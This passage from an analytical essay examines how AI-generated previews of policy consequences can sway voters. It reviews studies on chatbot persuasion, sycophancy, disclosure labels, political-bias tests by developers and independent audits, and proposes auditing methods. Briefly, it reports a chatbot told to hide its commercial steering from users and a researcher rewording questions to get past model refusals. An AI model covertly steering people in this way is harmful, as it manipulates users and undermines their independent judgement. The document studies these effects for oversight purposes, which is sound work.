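They ran these audits in 2023 and 2024. One of them, Solomon Messing, has since given newer models half of a phrase from state-coordinated media and asked for the rest. They completed the phrases much more often than older models did. A model can memorise a slogan without becoming biased towards its message, so this doesn't prove that the newer models are more biased, but it does suggest that their training data still includes the material. If the port agency asked a model how well a foreign state-owned company runs its terminals, the answer might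 depend on the language of the question.

Publishers can influence a model's answers by keeping their text away from it. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment that Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki ran in the week before Japan's February 2026 general election. They invented 36,300 voters with views on up to 12 issues and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, which party each voter should support. For voters with left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held similar positions.

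Hall and Miyazaki attribute this to the sources the models could read. Japan's major newspapers block AI companies' software from their sites to protect their copyright, while the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, is free to everyone. The party's website and newspaper were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated the newspaper as ordinary journalism. The major newspapers did not intend to help the Communists. A port simulator that searches the web could have a similar problem if port operators publish glowing accounts of automation for free and newspapers' investigations of those operators are not free.

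### The model's developer

The developer decides what to train a model on and how to correct its behaviour afterwards. Some effects of these choices are hard to see without comparing many outputs. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which people list the consequences of a development, then the consequences of those, and so on. They applied it to four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, an imitation of a dead relative, and an app for people seeking assisted dying.

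They ran the exercise ten times with each of three models, one from Meta and two from OpenAI. Social consequences dominated every time, and environmental ones were almost absent. That may partly reflect the subject, since all four uses concern personal support. But switching between these models would not have revealed the gap, and more runs probably would not have either, because the mix of topics barely changed when Fröhling and colleagues ran one of the OpenAI models 30 times. An agency could show its entire ensemble and still miss a kind of consequence that the model rarely produces.

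Governments have begun to put conditions on developers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. This rule does little about unintended gaps, such as the missing environmental consequences. The order also gives the government, as a large customer, a say in what counts as neutral.

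### The deploying agency or firm

Fröhling and colleagues also deployed their own simulation. In their first run, they gave the models no attitude towards AI, and over 90% of the final consequences were risks. They then gave six copies of the model one attitude each: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic and enthusiastic. The pessimistic copies still produced mostly risks, while the optimistic ones contributed more benefits.

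The balance between good and bad futures depended on the mix of attitudes. With four enthusiasts and two sceptics, the same model would probably have made the same technology look better. The researchers chose their six to cover the range of public opinion, which is reasonable, but it gives each attitude equal weight however many people hold it. They then dropped the benefits because they wanted a list of risks. If an agency reused that list as a preview, residents would see only what could go wrong.

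### The body that sets the question

PolicyEngine is a tool that calculates how policies affect households. Society in Silico's *Simulating Values* proposes forecasting what people would value after long reflection, simulating elections among people with those values, and using PolicyEngine to work out what the winning policies would do. PolicyEngine would only do the arithmetic. The policies it analyzed would depend on the forecast, and the forecast would depend on which questions somebody decided to ask.

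In a first test, the language model GPT-4o used past answers to 17 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, to predict the 2024 results. Its predictions were off by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 for a method that extended the existing trend and 10.6 for one that used the historical average. The chapter's claim that the model did 2.2 times better is correct for the comparison with the historical average, but the model did only 1.5 times better than the trend method. None of the methods predicted a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72% to 55%, which may partly reflect a change in how the survey was done.

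A forecast like this can't include a value that the survey left out. The author also calls it a "fair critique" that somebody has to decide what counts as reflection, and replies that such choices should be transparent and that other researchers could make different ones. That reply has some merit, but a resident who receives one official forecast doesn't benefit from the others that researchers could have made.

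### The user

Users influence what they see through the questions they type. Stefan Geiß compared chatbots, search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When he used ordinary queries, the chatbots gave issues and candidates much the same emphasis as the news did, but covered the major parties more evenly. When the queries included personal details such as an occupation or an ideology, the chatbots' emphasis shifted to different issues and parties.

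The Japanese experiment shows that a user and a publisher can both influence the same answer. Changing the invented voters' policy views moved the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing their gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7. A left-leaning voter would have been right to think that the advice reflected her views, but she would have had little reason to suspect that the newspapers' copyright policy also affected which left-leaning party the models recommended.

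### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

These actors could all have great control over a preview and still have little effect on what people want. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a system that should have had almost no effect. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled people with various values.

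For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as thinking partners, advocate no values, and never recommend a decision. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same models' output. It restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People who talked with a model moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who read the text. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as much as researchers usually achieve when they deliberately try to change people's values. Most of the difference came from self-enhancement, the group of values concerned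 with success and status. People did not report caring much less about others.

By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared. Participants' seven ratings of the models, including trust, likeability and intelligence, together explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which was not statistically significant. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest link, but a deployer could not have used these ratings to find out who had been influenced.

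It is unclear why the models moved people in this direction. Rahman and colleagues think the models themselves are the most likely source, because earlier research found that commercial models are biased towards the values of rich Western countries. But they did not measure whether the models discussed personal considerations more than social ones. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Whatever the cause, a resident who discusses the two port plans with a neutral assistant and votes straight afterwards might give more weight to her own prospects than she would have the next day.

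### What was said and how it was said

A chatbot can influence people by selecting information or by flattering them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment that tested these separately. Participants saw search results for or against ranked-choice voting, a system many people know little about, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The results were presented in a neutral or a very sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own.

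This suggests that choosing the content of a preview matters more than choosing how to present it. However, the study compared two slanted versions without a balanced one, which would have shown how far each moved people from where they started. Prior exposure to ranked-choice voting protected people against both influences. People who tended to believe that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slant. Surprisingly, those who already trusted AI were less susceptible. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

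### Noticing and warnings

People often fail to notice that a chatbot is steering them. In a book-shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that at most 35.1% of participants detected the steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 9.5% detected it. Most people who had kept the book they chose still wanted it after the researchers explained what had happened. They may have liked the book or been reluctant to admit a mistake.

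Since people rarely notice on their own, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that kind of notice on 1,500 British adults. Each rated their support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it.

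| What participants were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| That, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI anyway, so people learned nothing new from the label. Disclosing the aim gave them useful information and halved the shift. It also made them think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives a deployer a reason not to disclose the aim voluntarily.

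A more general warning may work too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told Americans that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on attitudes by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly. This work has not been peer-reviewed either.

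Other warnings have failed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Those who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than those who did not, but they felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no readier to repair the relationship. Warnings also failed to protect people who wrote with a biased assistant in experiments by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues.

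The warnings that worked concerned a chatbot arguing for a position, so people who were warned could look for weak points in its argument. Someone who has been flattered, or who wrote the biased sentence herself, has no opponent to argue with, and people viewing a consequence preview often have no declared opponent either. An agency can disclose that it wants plan A, but the engineer who dropped the poorest tenth from a crowded chart had no aim to disclose. Orchinik and Rand's general warning looks more useful for her chart because it mentions selective information. It resembles the one-line hint that reduced selection neglect in Enke's experiment.

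### The case for scepticism

Many political scientists doubt that any of this will matter much outside the laboratory. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to transform their politics. Most people follow little political news and will continue to do so, and it is hard to change public opinion lastingly on a large scale. In Norway, a small survey that Geiß ran alongside his comparison also suggested that chatbots had little impact on the election, because few voters used them and those who did mostly typed ordinary queries.

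Competition also limits framing. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that hearing rival frames changes the influence of each without eliminating it, and that a strong argument influences people more than a weak one they hear often. Voters in a national election hear many strong arguments and are hard to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found an effect more than three times as large, but they had picked issues on which earlier research had found people relatively easy to persuade, and they required participants to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas real voters could leave sooner.

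Even so, small shifts can decide a close vote. Suppose residents rate their support for plan A from 0 to 100, their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes for it. If a preview moved every resident by the same amount, the result would be:

| Shift towards plan A | Average support | Vote for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 42% |
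| 3.9 points (chatbot for a well-known candidate) | 48.9 | 48% |
| 6.3 points (chatbot for a policy, aim disclosed) | 51.3 | 52% |
| 12.6 points (chatbot for a policy, nothing disclosed) | 57.6 | 62% |

This is generous to the agency, because it assumes that every resident looks at the preview and votes before the effect wears off, and that a preview is as persuasive as a chatbot built to persuade. If only a third of residents looked at the preview, even the largest shift would leave plan A just short of a majority.

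The sceptics' best argument is that most people never see political material of this kind, or see it among many other things. This is true of a chatbot that people have to seek out, but less so of an official preview that arrives with the ballot paper. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* itself makes an exception for states, which may embed their preferred stories in AI systems whose development they control.

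### When the influence is largest

The AIM and ranked-choice voting experiments both suggest that people are easier to sway on unfamiliar topics. People are also easier to sway when they rely on a single source. Japan's voters could read the newspapers that the models could not, but a voter who relied on a chatbot would have missed them.

Timing also matters, but how much depends on the kind of influence. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured was gone within one task, so it could affect a vote cast on the same screen but probably not one cast a week later. Deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change moral judgements still had an effect after two weeks. An agency that sent out its preview two weeks before the ballot would give the short-lived shift time to fade and residents time to hear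 from the dockworkers' union, but it could not count on the effects of deliberate persuasion fading by themselves.

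## Auditing how a preview was selected

The port agency could announce that it wants plan A and still pick the runs for its leaflet after seeing all of them. To find out whether it did, an outside auditor has to compare the leaflet with the simulator's output. The auditor can check whether the agency published its selection rule before running the simulator, whether it kept every run, and whether the runs on the leaflet resemble the full ensemble. The auditor can also measure how much people's choices change when they see a different but equally accurate leaflet.

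### Rules and logs

A selection rule protects residents only if the agency commits to it before it knows the results. Showing the most typical run of each plan makes plan A look 25 points richer, while showing the worst run makes it look only 5 points richer. An agency that has already read its 2,000 runs can therefore choose whichever rule suits it. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, and many journals expect them to register what they will measure before a trial starts. The agency could likewise publish its rule, assumptions, metrics, baseline and number of runs in advance.

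If the rule is a random draw, the auditor also needs to know that the agency drew only once. The agency can ensure this by numbering its runs and publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then picks the runs using the numbers from a public lottery held the following week. An official can no longer keep drawing until he gets boom with stagnant, and any resident can repeat the calculation.

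The log should include the ensembles the agency abandoned. Otherwise the agency could try several assumptions about world trade, delete the ensemble with 500 booms and keep the one with 700. Companies that supply language models usually charge by the amount of text, so an auditor could look for missing runs by comparing the log with the bill.

Rerunning the simulation later is a poor substitute for a log. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, explains why language models are hard to audit. Developers change them, sometimes without saying so, and many answers vanish when the user closes the page. The same model can also behave differently in different software and may adapt to each user. An auditor who reran the port simulator six months later might get a different ensemble and be unable to tell whether the agency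 had tampered with its log or the developer had changed the model. If the preview were personalised, the agency would have to record what each resident saw, which creates a privacy problem because a system like AIM asks people how much cash they have and whom they would call in an emergency.

### How much a few runs can prove

Suppose an auditor has only the leaflet and the agency's claim that it drew runs at random. The leaflet shows three runs of plan A, and all three are booms. An honest draw would produce this result 34% of the time (0.7³), so it is hardly evidence of cheating. The case gets stronger as the number of runs grows:

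| Runs of plan A shown, all booms | Chance with an honest random draw |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 9 | 4% |
| 13 | 1% |
| 30 | About 2 in 100,000 |

Few leaflets would show thirty runs, but an auditor can combine an agency's leaflets over several years to catch a habit that no single leaflet would reveal. If the agency had published ten previews of different projects, each showing three runs of the plan it favoured, and each run had a 70% chance of a good outcome, thirty good outcomes would be just as suspicious as if they had all appeared in one leaflet.

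It also helps to check the runs for both plans together. Three booms under plan A and three stagnant runs under plan B would occur together by chance only 0.27% of the time (0.343 × 0.008). But a careful agency could choose a less extreme set, with three booms under A, and two steady runs and a stagnant one under B. A random draw produces that combination 13% of the time, so the auditor would have little reason to object. Average income in those runs is 140 under A and 105 under B, a gap of 35, which is more than double the true gap of 16.

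If the auditor has the log and the agency published its selection rule in advance, he doesn't need these probabilities. He applies the rule to the log and checks whether the result matches the runs on the leaflet. If even one run differs, the agency broke its own rule.

The auditor can also check whether the leaflet misleads people, whatever anyone intended. Three booms hide the risk of a bust whether they were drawn honestly or chosen on purpose. He can compare the leaflet's averages with the ensemble's (140 against 125 for income under plan A, 50 against 44 for the poorest tenth) and ask the agency to print both.

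### Trying several honest leaflets on people

A gap between the leaflet and the ensemble may not change anyone's vote, and an auditor needs an experiment to measure whether it does. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe a suitable model in *The Science Fiction Science Method*. They propose studying technologies that don't exist yet by randomly assigning people to different versions of a controlled simulation of the future and measuring what they think and do. In their own experiments on self-driving cars, they asked people to imagine different rules for unavoidable collisions, then recorded whether participants supported a government that enacted such a rule and whether they would buy the car. Some of this work used a conjoint design, which varies several features independently so that researchers can estimate how much each one matters.

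An auditor could do the same with the twelve port previews (four pairings of runs times three metrics). Each participant would see one preview at random and say how she would vote. Another group would see all three metrics for twenty runs, in the same proportions as the ensembles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 56% of the people who saw average income in a boom and a stagnant run chose plan A, compared with 41% of those who saw average income in a bust and a steady run. Whoever picks the runs could then shift support for plan A by 15 points. If the two plans were 6 points apart in the polls, the auditor should tell residents that the choice of leaflet could decide the vote.

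To have an 80% chance of detecting a swing at the 5% significance level when opinion is about evenly divided, an auditor needs roughly 390 people per group for a 10-point swing, 1,570 for 5 points and 9,800 for 2 points. A conjoint design can reduce the total by comparing everyone who saw average income with everyone who saw employment, whatever runs they saw. This works less well when the effect of the metric depends on the runs, as it does in the port example, where Plan A has the higher income for the poorest tenth only when the leaflet pairs a boom with a stagnant run. A small town may not have enough voters for the experiment.

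Rahwan and colleagues warn that such experiments may fail to predict the future because participants may not react as real users would, the real technology may differ from the simulated one, or society may change in the meantime. An auditor has an easier task, because the leaflet already exists and the participants can be people from the region. But paid participants probably read a leaflet more carefully than people who get it in the post, and the dockworkers' union may send out its own leaflet after the experiment ends. Rahwan and colleagues also worry that participants will respond to the experimenters' vision of the future, and that officials will fixate on precise but very uncertain numbers. A 15-point swing in the experiment could easily be 5 or 20 points in the referendum.

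A more serious problem is that the agency could run the same experiment privately to find the honest leaflet that wins plan A the most votes. Rahwan and colleagues point out that technology companies may increasingly do this kind of research and have little incentive to publish it. The auditor should therefore run the experiment and publish the results for every version. The agency could then be required to use the short leaflet whose readers voted most like the people who saw the fuller account. This would give the agency much less choice, although the fuller account would still come from its own simulator.

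### Testing a referendum question

Britain already has a public body, the Electoral Commission, that tests one part of what voters see. When the government proposes a referendum, the Commission assesses whether the question is easy to understand and whether its wording could lead voters towards one answer. In 2015, the government's bill for a referendum on EU membership contained the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no.

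The Commission found that voters understood the proposed yes-or-no question about remaining in the European Union, but some voters and campaigners thought it was unbalanced because it didn't mention leaving. The Commission advised adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with answers that named the two outcomes. Parliament agreed, and voters saw the new wording in June 2016. In 2012, the Scottish government had proposed a question beginning "Do you agree that" for Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. The Commission advised it to drop that phrase because it could encourage people to say yes.

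These cases show that an official body can review a selector's wording before a vote, and that governments will accept its advice. The Commission had an easier job than an auditor of previews would, because it was checking only one sentence. It relied largely on interviews and focus groups, which can show how people understand a question but not how many votes the wording would move, and the effect of the extra words in 2016 is unknown.

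The Commission also worked on questions after politicians had mostly settled the options. The British and Scottish governments agreed in 2012 that Scotland's referendum would ask a single question about independence. That kept a third option, more powers for Scotland within the United Kingdom, off the ballot, although polls suggested it was popular, and changing the question's wording could not have restored it.

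### How developers test for political bias

Companies that build language models test them for political balance. These tests were designed for chatbots, but a preview written by a language model could inherit the model's slant. The tests also show how developers audit themselves in practice.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one for a defence of Democratic healthcare policy and one for a defence of Republican policy. A second model then compares the two answers. If one is three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair scores badly. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics:

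| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic also counted how often a model acknowledged the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers. A model can therefore get a top score for even-handedness while giving many one-sided answers, as long as it does this for both sides.

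Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions from its Claude app, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. The app's instructions also don't apply automatically when another organisation builds a product on Claude, so the port agency couldn't assume that its simulator would score 94%.

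Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including of its own answers. Anthropic checked it by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models are more consistent. Consistent graders can still share a mistake, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that they can also interpret a definition differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A leaflet that gave each plan a page but filled one page with generalities could have the same fault.

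Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic published the test while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". Anthropic therefore had a commercial and political interest in a good result, but it also released the test questions and the grader's instructions so that others could repeat the work.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored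 about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in its political answers. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a politically slanted question, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the answers to such questions. The Decoder, a news site, noted that OpenAI had developed the test mainly for American English and used its own definitions.

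One-sided coverage is the fault closest to the port agency's problem. OpenAI recognises that an answer can be biased by what it emphasises or leaves out, even when every fact is correct. But its test excluded web searches and the system that decides which sources a model reads. A simulator that searches for evidence about other ports would make some of its most important choices while finding and selecting sources.

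Both companies have continued to cite these methods in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it reported a score within about a point of two earlier models. Because so many models score close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes them very well. Anthropic also updates its evaluations, which changes older models' scores, so readers can't safely compare figures from different announcements. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the previous year's evaluation and gives no newer scores.

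Developers still do most of this auditing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of its evaluations of those models itself. It has asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, disputes the independence of that review. It objects that one of the three, the Collective Intelligence Project, has received money from the Ford Foundation, which supports left-of-centre causes and reportedly bought $5 million of Anthropic's shares. These ties don't show that the reviewers are biased, but auditors picked by a developer may not reassure people who already distrust it.

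### Outside audits and continuous monitoring

Independent researchers have obtained quite different results. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology asked six models to write about 107 political issues in 77 kinds of task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared some 148,000 texts with the Swedish parties' positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and usually landed near the centre. Grok was the exception, deviating strongly on migration, crime and gender. A version of Grok had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. The Chalmers team may have used a newer version, but the two results are compatible either way, because a model can help both sides equally when they ask for arguments and still lean one way when nobody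 tells it which side to take.

An American test shows that the way people reach a model can change its answers. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes how Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Parikh reached the models through the interface that software developers use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to choose when he asked the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what most people experience. Parikh replied that simple changes to the question got around the refusals. A port agency would probably build its simulator on the developers' interface, so the results from that interface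 are the relevant ones.

GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Each model in effect chose its own metrics before comparing the candidates. A log of final answers would not show this, so an auditor of a simulator that searches the web also needs a record of its searches.

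Metaxa and Engler want such tests to run continuously. Every week, their AI Watchman project asks language models the same questions on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its usual level of refusals a week later. Metaxa and Engler concede that they can't show why. But an auditor who had tested the model a month earlier or later would have missed the change, and some residents might have used a preview that week. Lott's *Tracking AI* already tests chatbots every day. One of its tests is the Political Compass, a multiple-choice test that OpenAI criticises for covering only a narrow part of how people use chatbots.

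Monitoring is expensive because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times. For a simulator like the port agency's, twenty runs would be ample to show that plan A can go bust, since the chance of seeing no bust is less than 0.1% (0.7²⁰), but too few to measure the risk well. If a change to the model had cut the chance of a boom from 70% to 50%, a twenty-run test would miss the change about half the time. Metaxa and Engler also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, as social media companies have done, and they call for laws to protect this work.

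### What counts as balanced

Every audit of balance needs a definition, and a poor leaflet could satisfy any of the ones that researchers use. Harrison (2025), for example, reports on a study in which Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked Americans how slanted models' answers seemed to them. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. That is a different standard from Anthropic's, and applying each of them to the port gives different audits:

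| Definition of balance | What it would require of the leaflet | A poor leaflet that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment (Anthropic) | Equally detailed accounts of both plans | A boom under A and a stagnant run under B, described with equal care |
| A position near the centre (Chalmers) | No lean towards either the merchants or the dockworkers | One that plays down a real difference between the plans |
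| Perceived fairness (Harrison) | Residents on both sides call it fair | One with omissions that nobody notices |
| Match with the ensemble | The same averages and proportions as the full set of runs | One based on a skewed simulator |

Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality is always the right aim. They argue that misinformation is more common on one side of American politics, and cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. Readers may dispute this example, but the problem applies more generally. If plan A really does make the region richer, an auditor who marks the leaflet down for including that claim is penalising accuracy.

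The match with the ensemble depends entirely on the simulator, even though it looks like the most objective standard for a preview. If the agency's assumptions about world trade are too optimistic, a leaflet can match the log perfectly and still show too many booms. The auditor can ask for more ensembles run under other assumptions, but needs some reason to suspect the original ones. Changing the assumptions may not help if the model itself leaves something out, as in the experiments by Fröhling and colleagues, where environmental consequences hardly ever appeared.

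The log also contains nothing about options the agency never simulated. If the agency left out plan C, in which workers own part of the machinery, an auditor could still confirm that it followed its rule, kept every run and showed A and B in the right proportions. Even a randomised test of leaflets would compare only accounts of those two plans. Someone would have to look for futures missing from the log to discover that many residents would have preferred C.

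## Searching for futures that would change the decision

People who hope plan A will fail have the strongest reason to look for futures missing from the log. In adversarial scenario generation, a second party or a second AI model searches for plausible futures in which the favoured option does badly, and residents see these futures alongside the agency's.

Developers of self-driving cars already work this way. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on testing driving software, defines the task as finding the scenario ξ, within a set Ξ of possible scenarios, that maximises L(θ; ξ), where θ is the software and L measures how badly it drives. Engineers then retrain the software on the scenarios it failed and search again. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), language models can now write dangerous scenarios that seldom occur in ordinary driving.

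For the port, L should measure how far plan A falls behind plan B. If a collapse in world trade ruined both plans equally, A would do badly, but residents would have no reason to switch. A search could go like this:

1. The agency names the plan it favours. The opponent states what would count as a failure, such as plan A leaving the poorest tenth worse off than B would.
2. Both sides list the assumptions that could vary, such as world trade, the price of machinery and what rival ports do. They agree how far each could move, and give their evidence, before anyone sees results.
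3. The opponent runs both plans under many combinations of these assumptions and keeps the ones in which A fails. A language model can suggest events that nobody listed, such as a crane supplier going bankrupt.
4. Reviewers check each future for plausibility without being told which plan it hurts. They ask whether every assumption is within its range, whether the assumptions could hold together, and whether each event follows from the one before.
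5. The agency answers each future that passes. It may find a mistake, or show that a small change to plan A prevents the failure.
6. The leaflet shows the remaining futures with the agency's answers and some indication of how likely they are. An opponent of plan B does the same for B.

### Scenario discovery

Policy analysts developed much of this approach before language models could write scenarios. In robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, they test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions instead of first agreeing on a forecast. They look for the conditions under which the policy fails, change it and repeat. They want a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

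Scenario discovery is the step in which analysts describe the failures. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set it out in "Thinking inside the box" (2010). The analyst marks each run as a failure or not, then looks for a simple rule about the assumptions, known as a "box", that picks out the failures. Bryant explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that algorithms identify the plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

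Two numbers describe how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Suppose the port simulator's runs for plan A differ in what happens to port traffic, which depends on world trade. The rule "port traffic falls by more than a fifth" catches 240 of the 300 busts and 80 of the 700 booms. Its coverage is 240/300, or 80%, and its density is 240/320, or 75%. With invented figures for a stricter and a looser rule, the trade-off looks like this:

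| Port traffic falls by more than | Busts caught | Booms caught | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 150 | 10 | 50% | 94% |
| A fifth | 240 | 80 | 80% | 75% |
| A tenth | 285 | 190 | 95% | 60% |

A resident can use the middle rule even if she distrusts the simulator's forecast of trade. Outside the box, 60 of the 680 runs are busts, or about 9%. If p is the chance that traffic falls by a fifth, plan A's risk of a bust is 0.75p + 0.09(1 − p), which reaches 20% when p is about 17%. If she will accept a risk of at most 20%, she only has to judge whether traffic is more than 17% likely to fall by a fifth, which is easier than judging the chance of a bust. This still assumes that the simulator is right about what happens to plan A when traffic falls.

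Real boxes can be harder to read. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. Its algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes up to a tenth of them from the edge of one assumption's range, leaving a denser box. The first box it finds has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, so it contains 45 of the 89 runs of interest and no others. But the box restricts six assumptions at once, and few residents would remember a warning with six conditions. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) therefore judges scenarios by interpretability as well as coverage and density.

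### Choosing a short list

A search may find hundreds of futures in which plan A fails, many of them nearly identical. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes an optimisation method for shortening such a list. It combines two approaches, picking futures that expose a policy's weaknesses and picking futures that differ from each other as much as possible.

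A simple version shows why. Suppose the opponent has four futures and space for two:

| Future | Port traffic | Cost of machinery | Plan A's average income against B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls 35% | As expected | 27 behind |
| 2 | Falls 30% | As expected | 25 behind |
| 3 | As expected | 50% higher | 12 behind |
| 4 | Rises 30% | 30% lower | 35 ahead |

Choosing by weakness alone gives futures 1 and 2, which show plan A going wrong in the same way. Choosing by diversity alone gives 3 and 4, and plan A does very well in 4. If the opponent keeps only the futures in which A is behind and then picks the two that differ most, residents see 1 and 3, which show the plan going wrong in two different ways. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a 10% fall in traffic against a 10% rise in costs when measuring how much futures differ.

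### When opposed selectors reveal the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition brings out the facts when interested parties try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. A sophisticated audience that knows what each party wants may not need competition, because it can assume that any information a party withholds is unfavorable to that party. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed audience, but it can make up for the audience's lack of sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

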